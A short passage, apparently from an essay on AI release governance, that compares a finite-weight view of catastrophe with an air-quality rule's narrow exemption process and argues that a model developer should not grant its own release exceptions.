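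None of this would permit the release of a very valuable model that adds slightly too much risk. Huemer's approach, which gives a catastrophe a large but finite weight, could permit it. The air-quality rule has a narrower exception, which lets a state's governor request that a nonprofit hospital or school be exempt from the review. Whether AI needs such exceptions depends on how bad the severe harm is and how trustworthy the estimates are. The company that wants to release the model should not grant them.
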